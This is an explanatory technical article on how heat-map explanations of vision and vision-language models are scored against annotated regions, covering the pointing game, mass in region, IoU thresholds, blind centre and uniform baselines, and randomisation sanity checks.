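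Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, had annotators re-annotate all 123,287 COCO training and validation photographs, with instructions to draw tighter outlines and split up crowds. They then compared the new masks with the originals, scoring each set against the other as if it were a detector's output. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding every annotated object without adding extra ones. The two sets scored only 41 to 42 overall, and 25 to 26 for small objects. A standard detector trained on the original masks scored 37 against them.

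Annotators followed different rules about crowds, tiny objects and objects in front of others, so the low agreement does not mean that most masks are wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues regard neither set as better. Even at an IoU of 0.5, the score was only 62 to 63, so the two groups often disagreed about which objects to mark as well as where the edges were.

Chen and colleagues checked the validation and test sets of the RefCOCO family by hand for typos, inaccurate boxes and phrases that don't fit their object. They found faults in 14% of the annotations in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg. Removing the faulty cases raised the accuracy of the models they tested by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points but didn't change the models' ranking on any of the three datasets.

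These small gains show that many of the faults were mild. The figures imply that the best model still found the marked object in about 80% of the faulty cases in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. A heat map can still be tested fairly with a misspelt phrase, but not with a phrase attached to the wrong object.

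## How a heat map is scored against an annotated region

A word's heat map gets a localisation score from a simple formula that compares it with the word's annotated region. The formula usually measures where the map's highest point lies, how much of its heat falls inside the region, or how well its brighter parts overlap with the region. Researchers also have to decide how to prepare the map and the region, and these decisions can change which explanation method ranks first.

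### The three usual scores

In the formulas below, $A_i$ is the heat map's value at patch or pixel $i$, and $R$ is the annotated region.

The pointing game counts a hit when the highest value lies inside the region:

$$\text{hit} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \arg\max_i A_i \in R\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare maps made for image classifiers. They tested each method on classes that were in the photograph, whether or not the classifier had recognised them, to evaluate the maps rather than the classifier. They calculated accuracy for each class and then averaged across classes, so a rare class such as toasters counts as much as a common one such as people.

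A hit says nothing about the rest of the map. Mass in region uses all of it:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} A_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

This score has several names. Liu and colleagues call it "attention correctness", *Score-CAM* (2019) calls it "energy-based pointing game", Moeller and colleagues call it "Point Game Energy", and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls it "relevance mass accuracy".

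Rajabi and Košecká (2024), in *Q-GroundCAM*, propose what looks like a different score, an "inside/outside" ratio. They divide the heat inside the box by the heat outside it, take the logarithm and apply the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. But the sigmoid undoes the logarithm:

$$\sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{inside}}{\text{outside}}\right) = \frac{\text{inside}}{\text{inside}+\text{outside}}$$

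The result is mass in region again.

For the third score, the researcher picks a threshold $t$ and keeps the set $S_t$ of patches whose value is at least $t$. The score is the IoU of that set and the annotated region:

$$\text{IoU}_t = \frac{|S_t \cap R|}{|S_t \cup R|}$$

The pointing game and mass in region are still commonly used, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors.

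### An example with 16 patches

Suppose an explanation method produces the following map for "hat" in the photograph of the man in the orange hat. The 16 values sum to 1. The man's box covers the two middle columns, and the hat's box covers the two patches in bold.

| | Left | Middle left | Middle right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.02 | **0.30** | **0.10** | 0.02 |
| Row 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
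| Row 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Row 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The highest value, 0.30, lies in both boxes, so the map scores a hit for both the hat and the man. The mass in the hat's box is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The man's box contains those two patches and six others, for a total of 0.75.

At a threshold of 0.10, four patches remain: the two on the hat, one just below it on the man (0.12) and one in the background (0.11). The hat's box consists of the two hat patches, so the IoU for the hat is 2/4 = 0.50. Three of the four patches are in the man's box, and the box and the selected patches together cover nine, so the IoU for the man is 3/9 = 0.33.

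| Score | Hat's box | Man's box |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Mass in region | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| IoU at threshold 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The method made this map for "hat", but its mass score is much better for the man. When one box lies inside another, as about half the boxes in Flickr30k Entities do, the larger box contains all the heat in the smaller one and usually some more, so its mass score is at least as good. A hit in the smaller box is also a hit in the larger one. Only IoU penalises a map that leaves most of a box empty, and here the IoU is higher for the hat.

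### Preparing the map

Before calculating mass in region, some researchers rescale the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) includes this step in its formula. Rescaling can raise the score because subtracting the lowest value removes the same amount of heat from every patch, and most patches are usually outside the box. In the example, the lowest value is 0.02. Subtracting it leaves 0.36 in the hat's box out of a total of 0.68, so the mass score rises from 0.40 to 0.53. The order of the patches doesn't change, so the pointing-game result doesn't either.

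If a method can also mark patches as evidence against a word, the negative values partly cancel the positive ones in the total, and the share of the total inside a box can exceed 1. Moeller and colleagues avoid this by counting only positive values.

Published mass scores are hard to compare across papers. *Score-CAM* reports that more than 60% of the heat in its maps fell inside the object's box. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* gives 51.1% for the same method on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All six methods in that test scored between 47.8% and 52.4%, a narrower range than the gap between the two papers' figures for Score-CAM.

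Heat maps made from gradients tend to be speckled, and a single bright speck can decide the result of the pointing game. Zhang and colleagues therefore blurred the maps of three competing methods before scoring them, which slightly improved those methods' scores.

Models often produce a separate map for each word, so scoring a phrase of several words also requires a rule for combining the maps or their scores. For their test on Flickr30k Entities, Zhang and colleagues averaged the words' maps. Liu and colleagues scored each word's map separately and gave the phrase the highest score. They reasoned that in "a group of people" the map for "people" matters and the map for "of" does not. But this method also gives longer phrases more chances of a good score. Liu and colleagues found that averaging the words' scores instead did not change their main conclusion.

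With captioning models, researchers also choose whether to score phrases from human captions or from the model's own. Liu and colleagues' figure of 38% was for phrases in human captions, and it rose to 52% when the model wrote the captions. In that second test, they could score only the 909 phrases that also appeared word for word in a human caption of the same photograph, compared with more than 14,000 in the first. These 909 phrases had larger boxes on average, which accounts for part of the rise.

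### Ties for the highest point

The pointing game assumes that a map has one highest point. Rajabi and Košecká checked this for four models that match images with text, using maps from Grad-CAM or a variant of it. They looked for separate peaks in each map and counted the cases in which the highest peaks were tied, with at least one inside the box and at least one outside. In these cases, the result depends on which peak the software happens to pick.

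On the 14,481 test phrases from Flickr30k Entities, this happened 965 times (6.7%) for the larger of two versions of a model called BLIP and 317 times (2.2%) for the smaller one. It happened 10 times for a third model and never for CLIP.

Ties are frequent enough to affect close comparisons. On one RefCOCO+ test set, the smaller BLIP model scored 46.96% in the pointing game and the larger one 46.71%. Ties affected 4.1% of the smaller model's cases and 9.2% of the larger model's, so a different tie-breaking rule could easily reverse the order. Researchers could give a tied map partial credit, such as half a hit when one of two tied peaks is in the box, but they would have to check for ties first.

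### Preparing the region

An object's mask lies inside its box, so replacing the box with the mask can lower the pointing-game and mass scores but never raise them. The effect is small for a sheep seen from the side and large for a ski held at an angle, because most of the ski's box is snow. Zhang and colleagues used boxes for PASCAL VOC and masks for COCO. With the same network, their best method scored 85.1% on PASCAL VOC and 53.8% on COCO. Most of the difference is probably because COCO's photographs are more crowded and its objects often smaller, but the stricter regions must account for some of it.

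They also added a 15-pixel margin around every region. One of the methods they tested produces maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side, and without a margin it might have missed just because its cells are so large. The margin matters much more for small objects. A square object 32 pixels wide grows to 62 pixels, which nearly quadruples its area, while one 300 pixels wide gains only about 21%. In the 16-patch example, a peak on the man's forehead, just below the hat, could count as a hit on the hat.

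About a fifth of the phrases in the usual Flickr30k Entities test have more than one box: 2,907 of 14,481, by Ma's count. Suppose a map for "two friends" puts half its heat on each friend and fills both boxes, which are the same size and far apart. Its score depends on the rule:

- *Any box.* The map needs to match only one of the boxes. It gets a hit, but its mass and IoU are both 0.50 for either friend, although the map is perfect.
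- *Each box.* Every box counts as a separate test. The highest point can lie on only one friend, so the map gets one hit and one miss.
- *All boxes together.* The region is the area that the two boxes cover. The map gets a hit, a mass of 1 and an IoU of 1.
- *One merged box.* The region is the smallest rectangle around both boxes. The map gets a hit and a mass of 1, but the space between the friends lowers its IoU.

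*MDETR* names the first and last of these as the two rules that phrase grounding researchers use, and reports results for both because earlier papers had not agreed on one. *Neural Sequential Phrase Grounding (SeqGROUND)* (2019) uses the area the boxes cover together.

Merging boxes can raise but never lower a heat map's pointing-game and mass scores, because the merged box contains all the others. If two small objects are in opposite corners, the merged box covers the whole photograph and every possible map gets full marks. Rajabi and Košecká used merged boxes, so their pointing-game figures include this advantage. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) went further and merged all the annotations of a photograph into one region.

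The rule also matters when a system predicts boxes instead of heat maps. *Extending Phrase Grounding with Pronouns in Visual Dialogues* (2022) tests systems built on MDETR and reports higher scores with merged boxes than with the any-box rule in every comparison, in one case 42.1% against 34.5%.

### Choosing a threshold

IoU depends heavily on the threshold. In the 16-patch example, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.11 drops the second hat patch and halves the IoU for the hat. At 0.05, the IoU is much higher for the man than for the hat.

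| Threshold | Patches kept | IoU with hat | IoU with man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.11 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Researchers set thresholds in several ways. Rajabi and Košecká keep every pixel above half the maximum value. Others keep a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 10%. Zhang and colleagues tested how well maps locate the main object in ImageNet photographs, using a multiple of each map's average value as the threshold. They tuned the multiple for each method on other images. The best multiples ranged from 0 to 5, so using the same one for every method would have put some at a disadvantage.

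In that test, they also drew the tightest box around the remaining pixels and counted the map as correct if this box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the human-drawn box. Plummer and colleagues use the same limit for phrase grounding. Drawing a box makes the result sensitive to stray bright spots. In the example at threshold 0.10, the tightest box around the four remaining patches covers six patches because it must include the background patch on the right. Its IoU with the hat is 2/6 = 0.33, so the map fails. The four patches alone have an IoU of 0.50, which would have passed.

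*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a version of the pointing game with a threshold, which other researchers had introduced because they found the original game too forgiving. Every pixel above the threshold counts as a hit or a miss, and the threshold is set so that these pixels hold a chosen share of the map's total heat. For the hat, the top patch holds 30% of the heat and scores 100%, while the top four patches together hold 63% and score 50%. The paper's proposed method scored highest of those compared when the threshold let through at least 67% of the heat, but not at every lower setting.

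Rank accuracy, another score from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, does not require the researcher to choose a threshold. It is the share of the map's K highest pixels that lie inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region. The hat has two patches, and the top two in the map are 0.30 and 0.12. Only one of these is in the hat, so the rank accuracy is 0.50.

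### When the scores disagree

A second map for "hat" shows how the ranking of two methods can depend on the metric. Suppose it gives 0.25 to each of the hat's patches, 0.26 to the man's face and very little to anything else. Its mass in the hat's box is 0.50, better than the first map's 0.40, and its IoU at threshold 0.10 is 0.67 instead of 0.50. But its highest point is on the face, so it counts as a miss in the pointing game.

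Zhang and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with two versions of their method. The basic version traces a class score back through the network to the parts of the image that support it. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes whatever the two have in common. On PASCAL VOC, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game, compared with 79.3% for the basic version. In the ImageNet test, which required a box around the whole object, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images, compared with 38.7% for the basic version. They explain that the contrastive map usually marks just the most distinctive part of an object, which is ideal for pointing to the object but poor for covering it.

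The choice of metric can also change which model scores best. In Rajabi and Košecká's tests on Flickr30k Entities, CLIP had the highest thresholded IoU (0.23) but came second in the pointing game (75.4%). A version of ALBEF, another model that matches images and text, scored highest in the pointing game (87.7%) but had an IoU of only 0.16.

Karimzadeh and colleagues compared five explanation methods on 100 COCO photographs, using DINO, a network that learned from images without labels. Their own method, which draws a smooth outline around the important area, led clearly on mass in region, with 0.65 against 0.54 for the runner-up. They also claim the best rank accuracy on COCO, but in their DINO results two older gradient methods are slightly ahead, at 0.492 against 0.481, a difference too small to mean anything with so few photographs. The lead on mass in region is partly due to how the map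 is drawn. An outline filled with one value has no faint heat in the background, and faint heat over a large area greatly lowers a map's mass in region but may hardly affect the order of its highest pixels.

### Testing the choices systematically

In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) varied these choices one at a time. They trained a classifier on each of four datasets: 1,400 images of circles, squares and triangles; 1,400 three-dimensional images of solid shapes; 6,000 slices from brain MRI scans; and 1,110 chest CT scans. None contains everyday photographs, so the results do not directly show how large the effects are on Flickr30k or COCO.

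For every object or diseased area, they derived an outline, a box and a point near the centre from a single mask. All four formats therefore describe the same region, and disagreement between annotators cannot affect the comparison.

They then scored four explanation methods that produce very different maps. Grad-CAM makes coarse blobs. Saliency shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image changes step by step into the real one. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM's blobs with a map of fine detail.

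The scores were IoU, the pointing game, mass in region and Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two shapes are at their worst-matching point. Each score had a "hard" version, in most cases calculated on the top 10% of pixels, and a "soft" version that uses the heat values directly. Soft IoU, for example, compares the map with a region whose pixels all have the value 1:

$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \min(A_i, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(A_i, R_i)}$$

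The soft pointing game raises every value in the heat map to some power, which gives high values more weight, and then computes mass in region. Squaring the values in the 16-patch example would increase the hat's share from 0.40 to 0.71. As the power grows, the result approaches that of the ordinary pointing game.

To combine the scores, Karagoz and colleagues expressed each as the number of standard deviations from the average of the four methods. The table lists the method with the highest combined result. Where it lists two methods, the first is for soft scores and the second for hard scores.

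| Dataset | Mask | Box | Outline | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, then Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
| Solid shapes | Integrated Gradients, then Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients, then Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients, then Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Brain MRI | Guided Grad-CAM, then Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM, then Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM, then Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM, then Grad-CAM |
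| Chest CT | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency, then Grad-CAM |

Switching from soft to hard scores changed which method scored highest in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and annotation format. The largest change was for solid shapes with outlines, where Integrated Gradients went from first place to last. For flat shapes with hard scores, the top method also depended on the annotation format, with Integrated Gradients scoring highest against a mask and Grad-CAM against a box around the same shape.

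The combined results also hide disagreements between individual scores. For flat shapes with boxes, Grad-CAM was far ahead on soft IoU, probably because its blobs fill a box well. In the soft pointing game, Grad-CAM was slightly below average, while Guided Grad-CAM was well above average.

Karagoz and colleagues also recomputed the hard scores with thresholds ranging from the top 1% of pixels to all of them. The pointing game score barely changed, as one would expect, because every threshold keeps the highest point. IoU and mass in region changed moderately, and Hausdorff distance changed the most. Scores were less stable for maps with widely scattered heat than for compact ones.

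Their own analysis of soft and hard scores had a slightly different aim, which was to find the annotation format in which a method does best compared with its rivals. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.67 for flat shapes, 0.42 for solid shapes and brain scans, and −0.17 for chest scans. The chest-scan figure is the most striking but also the least reliable, because only 50 of the chest scans in the test had annotations.

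The combined results are measured in standard deviations, which stretches small differences between methods to the same scale as large ones, so the winner can change even when the original scores were close. Repeatedly resampling the test images gave much the same soft results for three of the datasets, so most of those differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but some may be too small to matter.

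Karagoz and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting several scores and showing how they vary with the threshold. They also advise matching the score to the kind of map, such as using overlap scores for compact blobs. Matching is useful for studying one method, but in a comparison between methods it would let each one be judged by the score that favors it most. A fair comparison requires researchers to choose the score before they see the maps.

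### Why four measures once agreed

Liu and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the four measures they tested are similar. They compared mass in region with three measures of the distance between the attention map and an ideal map, which spreads its heat evenly over the annotated region and has none outside. These were L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences), L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) and KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Across the phrases of the Flickr30k test set, the rank correlation between any two of the four was above 0.96. They kept mass in region as the most intuitive.

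The high correlation has a lot to do with the maps. They are nearly even: on average, they put only about six percentage points more attention inside the box than a completely even map would. For an even map over $N$ cells and a box that covers a fraction $a$ of them, the four measures are

$$\text{mass} = a, \qquad L_1 = 2(1-a), \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\left(\tfrac{1}{a}-1\right)}, \qquad \text{KL} = -\ln a$$

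On a completely even heat map, all of the measures depend only on the size of the box. A larger box raises the mass and lowers all three distances, so the measures rank the phrases in the same order and correlate perfectly. The real maps are not completely even, but they are close enough for box size to dominate the scores.

L1 distance and mass are also nearly the same measure for any map without a sharp peak in the box. If the box covers $n$ cells and none has a value above $1/n$, the L1 distance is exactly $2(1-\text{mass})$. Even the first hat map meets this condition, since both of its hat patches are below 0.50, so its L1 distance is 2 × (1 − 0.40) = 1.20.

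Karagoz and colleagues compared different methods on the same objects, so no method had the advantage of larger boxes. Their maps range from blobs to scattered dots, and some of their scores depend on a single point or a threshold, unlike the four measures that Liu and colleagues compared. Both findings can therefore be correct. The correlation shows that the four measures tend to give high scores to the same phrases when applied to one model's attention. Testing whether they also rank the same explanation method best would require keeping the phrases fixed and changing the method.

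## What a heat map can score without explaining the model

A heat map can peak inside the right box for reasons unrelated to the model. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle of the frame, and many boxes are large, so always marking the centre of the image will get a lot of hits. A map made without using the model is a blind baseline. A localisation score means little unless it is compared with the scores of blind baselines on the same images.

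### Always pointing at the centre

Zhang and colleagues included the centre of the image as a baseline when they introduced the pointing game. They took three classifiers that had learned from ImageNet, retrained only the output layer on PASCAL VOC or COCO, and made a map for every object class in each photograph. They also scored a difficult subset, in which the class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. These are the results, in per cent, for the network that gave the best scores:

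| | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Plain gradients | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Their method, basic version | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Their method, contrastive version | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The contrastive version beats the centre baseline by 15.6 points on VOC and by 26.1 on COCO, so its 53.8% on COCO is better evidence than its 85.1% on VOC. Its lead grows to 29.7 points on the difficult VOC photographs, so including the easy ones cuts the lead by about half.

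Some heat maps scored lower than the baseline of always choosing the centre of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time, scored 68.1% on VOC with an older network. Without the baseline for comparison, the method would seem to find the object about two times out of three.

To test heat maps on phrases from Flickr30k Entities, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict about 18,000 tags from 6 million stock photographs, then made a heat map for each phrase. A separate program proposed 500 segments of each test photograph, and the researchers ranked the segments by the heat inside them, with a penalty for size. The top segment matched the human box for 28.5% of phrases with the basic maps and 26.2% with the contrastive ones. With the program's own ranking, which does not use the phrase, the figure was 10.7%.

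The contrastive maps found 21.2% of the phrases whose boxes were smaller than a quarter of the image, compared with 15.0% for the basic maps and 7.7% for the blind ranking. Plain gradients found 24.3% of all phrases but only 7.6% of these, so their whole advantage over the blind ranking came from large boxes.

### The middle of a Flickr30k photograph

In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) used the pointing game on Flickr30k Entities to test heat maps from a captioning model that has no attention weights. They divided each photograph into 64 cells, gave the model one cell at a time, and recorded the probability it assigned to each word of a human caption. A word's heat map is brightest in the cells for which the model assigned that word the highest probability.

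| Type of phrase | Random point | Centre | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.318 | 0.647 | 0.601 |
| Clothing | 0.151 | 0.397 | 0.360 |
| Body parts | 0.100 | 0.201 | 0.194 |
| Instruments | 0.179 | 0.496 | 0.458 |
| Vehicles | 0.275 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Scenes | 0.524 | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| Other | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.427 |
| Animals | 0.240 | 0.599 | 0.690 |
| All phrases | 0.268 | 0.492 | 0.501 |

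On average, the method beat always choosing the centre of the picture by less than one percentage point. It did worse than the centre for people, clothing, instruments and body parts, and was far ahead only for animals. This may be because the network that processed the images had learned from ImageNet, which has hundreds of animal classes. Ramanishka and colleagues suggest instead that animals tend to be away from the middle of the picture, but the centre falls on animals nearly as often as on people.

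A score of 0.501 can't establish that the maps follow the words, because a map that ignores the words does about as well. The similar average doesn't mean that the method only marks the centre, though, since two maps can each hit a different half of the phrases.

The same method looks much better on mass in region, the share of heat that falls inside the box. It averaged 0.473, compared with 0.325 for a uniform map, which spreads its heat evenly. The method scored higher than the uniform map for every type of phrase, including people (0.570 against 0.410).

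The two results differ mainly because the uniform map is a much weaker baseline than the centre. The share of a uniform map's mass inside a box equals the share of the image that the box covers, which is also the chance that a random point lands there. Beating a uniform map is therefore like beating a random point in the pointing game, which the method also did easily, scoring 0.501 against 0.268.

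The uniform map scores higher than the random point (0.325 against 0.268) at least partly because of cropping. For the mass test, the researchers followed Liu and colleagues, who shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels and kept the central 224 × 224 square. This discards almost half of a 3:2 photograph, so a box in the middle fills nearly twice as large a share of the cropped image as it did of the original.

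Ramanishka and colleagues don't report a mass-in-region score for a centred map, but it is easy to estimate. A map with all its heat at the centre scores 1 when the box contains the centre and 0 when it does not, so its average score equals its pointing-game accuracy, which was 0.492. Cropping would change this figure somewhat, as would leaving out phrases whose box fills the image. Still, a map that uses neither the model nor the phrase would probably score about as well as the method, which scored 0.473.

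Other methods from those years had the same difficulty with Flickr30k. *Learning Unsupervised Visual Grounding Through Semantic Self-Supervision* (2018) trained a network to find what several captioned images have in common and scored its maps on three datasets. One of them was Visual Genome, which has about 50 described regions per photograph, many of them inconspicuous. A phrase-blind map, made by averaging the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, served as an extra baseline. All figures are pointing-game accuracy in per cent:

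| | Flickr30k Entities | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|
| Random cell | 27.2 | 11.2 |
| Phrase-blind map | 35.4 | 18.0 |
| Centre | 49.2 | 20.6 |
| Excitation Backprop (Zhang's method) | 42.4 | 19.3 |
| Semantic self-supervision | 49.1 | 30.0 |

On Flickr30k, the new method scored no better than a blind baseline that always picks the centre of the image, but on Visual Genome it scored 9.5 points higher. Flickr30k captions mention what stands out in a photograph, which is usually in the middle, so a method can be better than the baseline without scoring higher on this dataset.

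Later systems scored well above the centre baseline. *Relation-aware Instance Refinement for Weakly Supervised Visual Grounding* (2021) reports 78.6% on Flickr30k Entities for a system that chooses among boxes from an object detector. The detector had learned from human-drawn boxes in other datasets, which gave the system a large advantage over maps from a captioning model.

### Large boxes and a control for size

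Liu and colleagues divided phrases from their model's own captions into three equal groups by box size:

| Box size | Uniform map | Attention map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Large | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The highest score, 0.81 for large boxes, is mostly due to their size. For small boxes, the model put twice as much attention in the box as a uniform map would. Liu and colleagues regard success on small objects as stronger evidence that a model understands an image, which seems right. But three quarters of the attention for phrases with small boxes still fell outside the box.

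A control for position should therefore hold size constant. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, did this for chest X-rays, where anatomy rather than a photographer determines where things are. Qiu trained classifiers to recognise findings such as an enlarged heart, turned their heat maps into boxes, and compared these with 984 boxes drawn by radiologists. Qiu counted a prediction as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box met a lenient threshold of 0.1.

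For each prediction, Qiu made control boxes of the same size as the predicted box by shifting it, placing it at random or putting it at the centre of the image. Qiu then compared the predicted boxes with the best control for each finding. With one common network, Grad-CAM averaged 0.533 and its best controls 0.363. Class activation mapping, an older relative of Grad-CAM, averaged 0.484 against 0.371. Boxes whose positions had nothing to do with the map therefore achieved more than two thirds of each method's score.

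An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a fixed box was correct for that finding every time on a related overlap measure. Qiu therefore left it out of the count. Of the seven other findings, the two methods reliably beat their controls on only two to four, depending on the method, the network and the measure. On a second dataset, with 2,744 boxes, Grad-CAM's average was slightly below its controls' average (0.598 against 0.606).

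These results would mean little if nobody could beat the controls, so Qiu treated the outlines of three radiologists as predictions and compared them with outlines by two others. The radiologists beat their own controls on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison. The lower end overlaps with the heat maps' results, so the gap between people and methods is less certain than the averages suggest.

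A low score can also contain information. Grad-CAM found only 13% of nodules, which are small spots on the lung. But whenever only one of Grad-CAM and its control was correct, which happened in 7 to 10 cases, it was Grad-CAM.

Qiu also proposes a new method that multiplies the classifier's map by a map of how unusual each patch is compared with other X-rays. The second map comes from a network trained without disease labels. With the same common network, the new method beat its controls on five or six of the seven findings, although Qiu designed it using the boxes it was scored on. But it was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu hid patches and tracked the classifier's output, so a map can evidently get better at finding disease while getting worse at explaining the classifier.

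### Maps for the wrong object

Boxes are often nested, which creates another shortcut besides position and size. A map for "an orange hat" can also score a hit for "a man", so a method could ignore the phrase completely, highlight whatever stands out, and still score hits for several phrases in the caption.

In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) devised the restricted pointing game to check how well a heat map can score without explaining the model. For each VOC photograph containing several classes of object, they made only one map, for the network's top predicted class, and scored it against every class in the picture.

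Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a car, well apart. A perfect method scores 100% in the ordinary game but 50% in the restricted game, because its map for "dog" hits the dog and misses the car. A method that marks the dog whichever class it is asked about scores 50% in both games. The useful measure is therefore the drop in score from the ordinary game to the restricted one.

| Method | Ordinary game | Restricted game | Similarity of maps for different classes |
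|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.1 | 48.9 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 66.2 | 54.1 | 0.37 |
| Plain gradients | 52.7 | 45.1 | 0.44 |
| Excitation Backprop, basic version | 50.6 | 50.0 | 0.99 |
| Guided Backprop | 48.7 | 47.5 | 0.99 |

The last column is the correlation between the maps for the network's most likely and least likely classes. For Excitation Backprop and Guided Backprop, the two maps are almost the same. Both methods keep only positive signals as they work back from the output to the image, and Khakzar and colleagues argue that the resulting maps therefore show the prominent objects, whichever class the researcher chooses.

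The Excitation Backprop results are for the version without contrast. The contrastive version uses a subtraction meant to correct this problem. This subtraction probably explains much of its lead on the difficult VOC photographs, where another object is always present.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether some maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the network's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random. At each step they remade the map and measured how similar it was to the original. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot.

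Another test compared the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled ones. The second network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and it could only guess on new images.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM. In the Integrated Gradients map, a bird in the photograph remained visible after much of the network was random, but which pixels counted for the class and which against it changed almost immediately.

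Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that hardly changed with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. Objects usually have more edges than sky or a plain wall, so an edge map would probably score higher than a uniform map on mass in region, even though it contains no information about the model.

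In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much the scrambling test proves. They point out that many test images contain one centred object and little else. A random network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, so the map would look right before and after scrambling.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which this could not happen. In one, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Plain gradients did the same, so both methods passed. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop can respond to training. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

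Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that a map of pure noise gets an excellent result on these checks while explaining nothing, because it changes completely each time it is generated. They add that noisy methods, including plain gradients, benefit from this.

The other objection is that scrambling starts with the upper layers, and until it reaches the lower ones, they work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. A faithful map should then leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. In a test that hid patches of the image, Guided Backprop outperformed plain gradients, though it ranked below them in the scrambling test. Binder and colleagues conclude that scrambling should not be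 used to rank methods.

Their point about intact lower layers is weaker when the whole network is random, and Guided Backprop barely changed even then. It is safest to conclude that a map needs an explanation if it survives complete scrambling, and has only met a minimum requirement if it changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations, likewise calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scrambles every layer and leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised most.

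*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, connects the check to localisation scores. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, placed its highest points on diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did. But when the researchers scrambled the final classification layer, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The researchers had good reason to warn readers about SmoothGrad's higher pointing score, although the test used only 40 images.

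### Controls for a localisation score

A sound report gives a method's score next to the scores of a centred map, a uniform map, maps for the wrong phrase and maps from a scrambled model. Every score should use the same phrases, cropping, margins and rule for multiple boxes. For example, merging boxes favours the centred map, because a merged box can contain the centre of the photograph even if none of the original boxes does.

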